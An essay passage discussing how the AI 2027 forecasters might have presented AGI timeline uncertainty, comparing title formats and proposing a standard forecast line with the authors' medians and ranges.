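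In his summary of METR's report, Zvi gave readers a clear warning without asking them to believe the outcome was certain. He wrote that "We are running out of time", then listed ways events could turn out differently. Governments or the companies themselves could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or AI research could run into a bottleneck.

### Alternatives to a single year

The authors had several other ways to present the date in April 2025.

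| Format | Clarity | Reach | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year in the title | Simple, but readers may take it as the expected date | High, because it is short and easy to repeat | Easy to check, but the result says little about a forecast that gave the year a minority chance |
| A range in the title | Shows that the date is uncertain, but may seem to exclude everything outside it | Lower if the range is wide | Good only if the authors state the probability of the range |
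| Several scenarios | Shows that events could go at different speeds | Journalists may report only the most dramatic one | Poor unless each scenario has a probability |
| A story without dates | Puts the attention on what happens | Uncertain, because the title loses its sense of urgency | Poor for the date, but possible for the order and speed of events |
| A standard forecast line | Best for anyone who needs to use the forecast | Low as a headline | Best, if people can agree on the milestone |

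A range has to be narrow enough to be useful. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3–12%, even though the wider forecast is more likely to be right. Lifland's 80% range for when a Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive covered more than two decades, so putting it in the title would have been honest but of almost no use to readers.

"AI 2028–2031" would have been a neater title, since these were Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, but it could have been misread as the range of likely arrival dates. Lifland gave a 20–25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and 50% by his median in 2031, which leaves only about a 25–30% chance of it arriving between those dates, much less than most readers would expect a range in a title to cover.

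Publishing several scenarios would counteract the pull of a single detailed story, because the stories with later dates would have their own characters and causes. But each scenario takes a lot of work. The first took more than a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that other people would write some of the rest. They announced on the front page that they planned to give thousands in prizes for the best alternatives. Each scenario would also need a probability. If a team publishes one for 2027, one for 2030 and one for 2035 without them, at least one will probably look prescient whatever happens.

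A story can also leave out calendar dates without becoming vague. AI 2027 could have used real dates through 2026, while it was extrapolating existing trends, and then counted months from the arrival of the SC. The SAR would come in month 5 or 6 and superintelligence in month 9. Readers could still test the early predictions and the speed of the takeoff, and the story wouldn't seem out of date if the SC arrived in 2029. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 partly because they found claims about the future frustratingly vague, and "month 9" is easier to ignore than December 2027. Some readers thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, though nobody can check this.

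A standard line has room for what a title has to leave out. For the August 2026 forecast of Lifland and colleagues, it could read:

> In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. At that milestone, the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, with an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median is January 2029, with a range of January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's is January 2030, with a range of June 2027 to October 2070.

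A journalist who copied this line would name the right person, milestone and statistic, all of which the reports of January 2026 got wrong. Critics could also use it to score the forecasts. If nobody slows development and no AC exists by April 2030, that will count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly at all against Lifland's. The line still has no figure for the end of 2027, which an official with that deadline would need.

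It is too long for a headline, and people who don't know what a median is will need a plain sentence. One forum commenter suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out the event before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another commenter liked this wording for policymakers but doubted it would work on his friends.

AI 2027 could have kept its memorable title and made its forecast clear by adding one sentence directly below it. Based on figures the authors later gave, that sentence could have read: "We chose 2027 because it is one of the most likely years for AGI, but Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will come later, and Lifland thinks there is at least a 75% chance."
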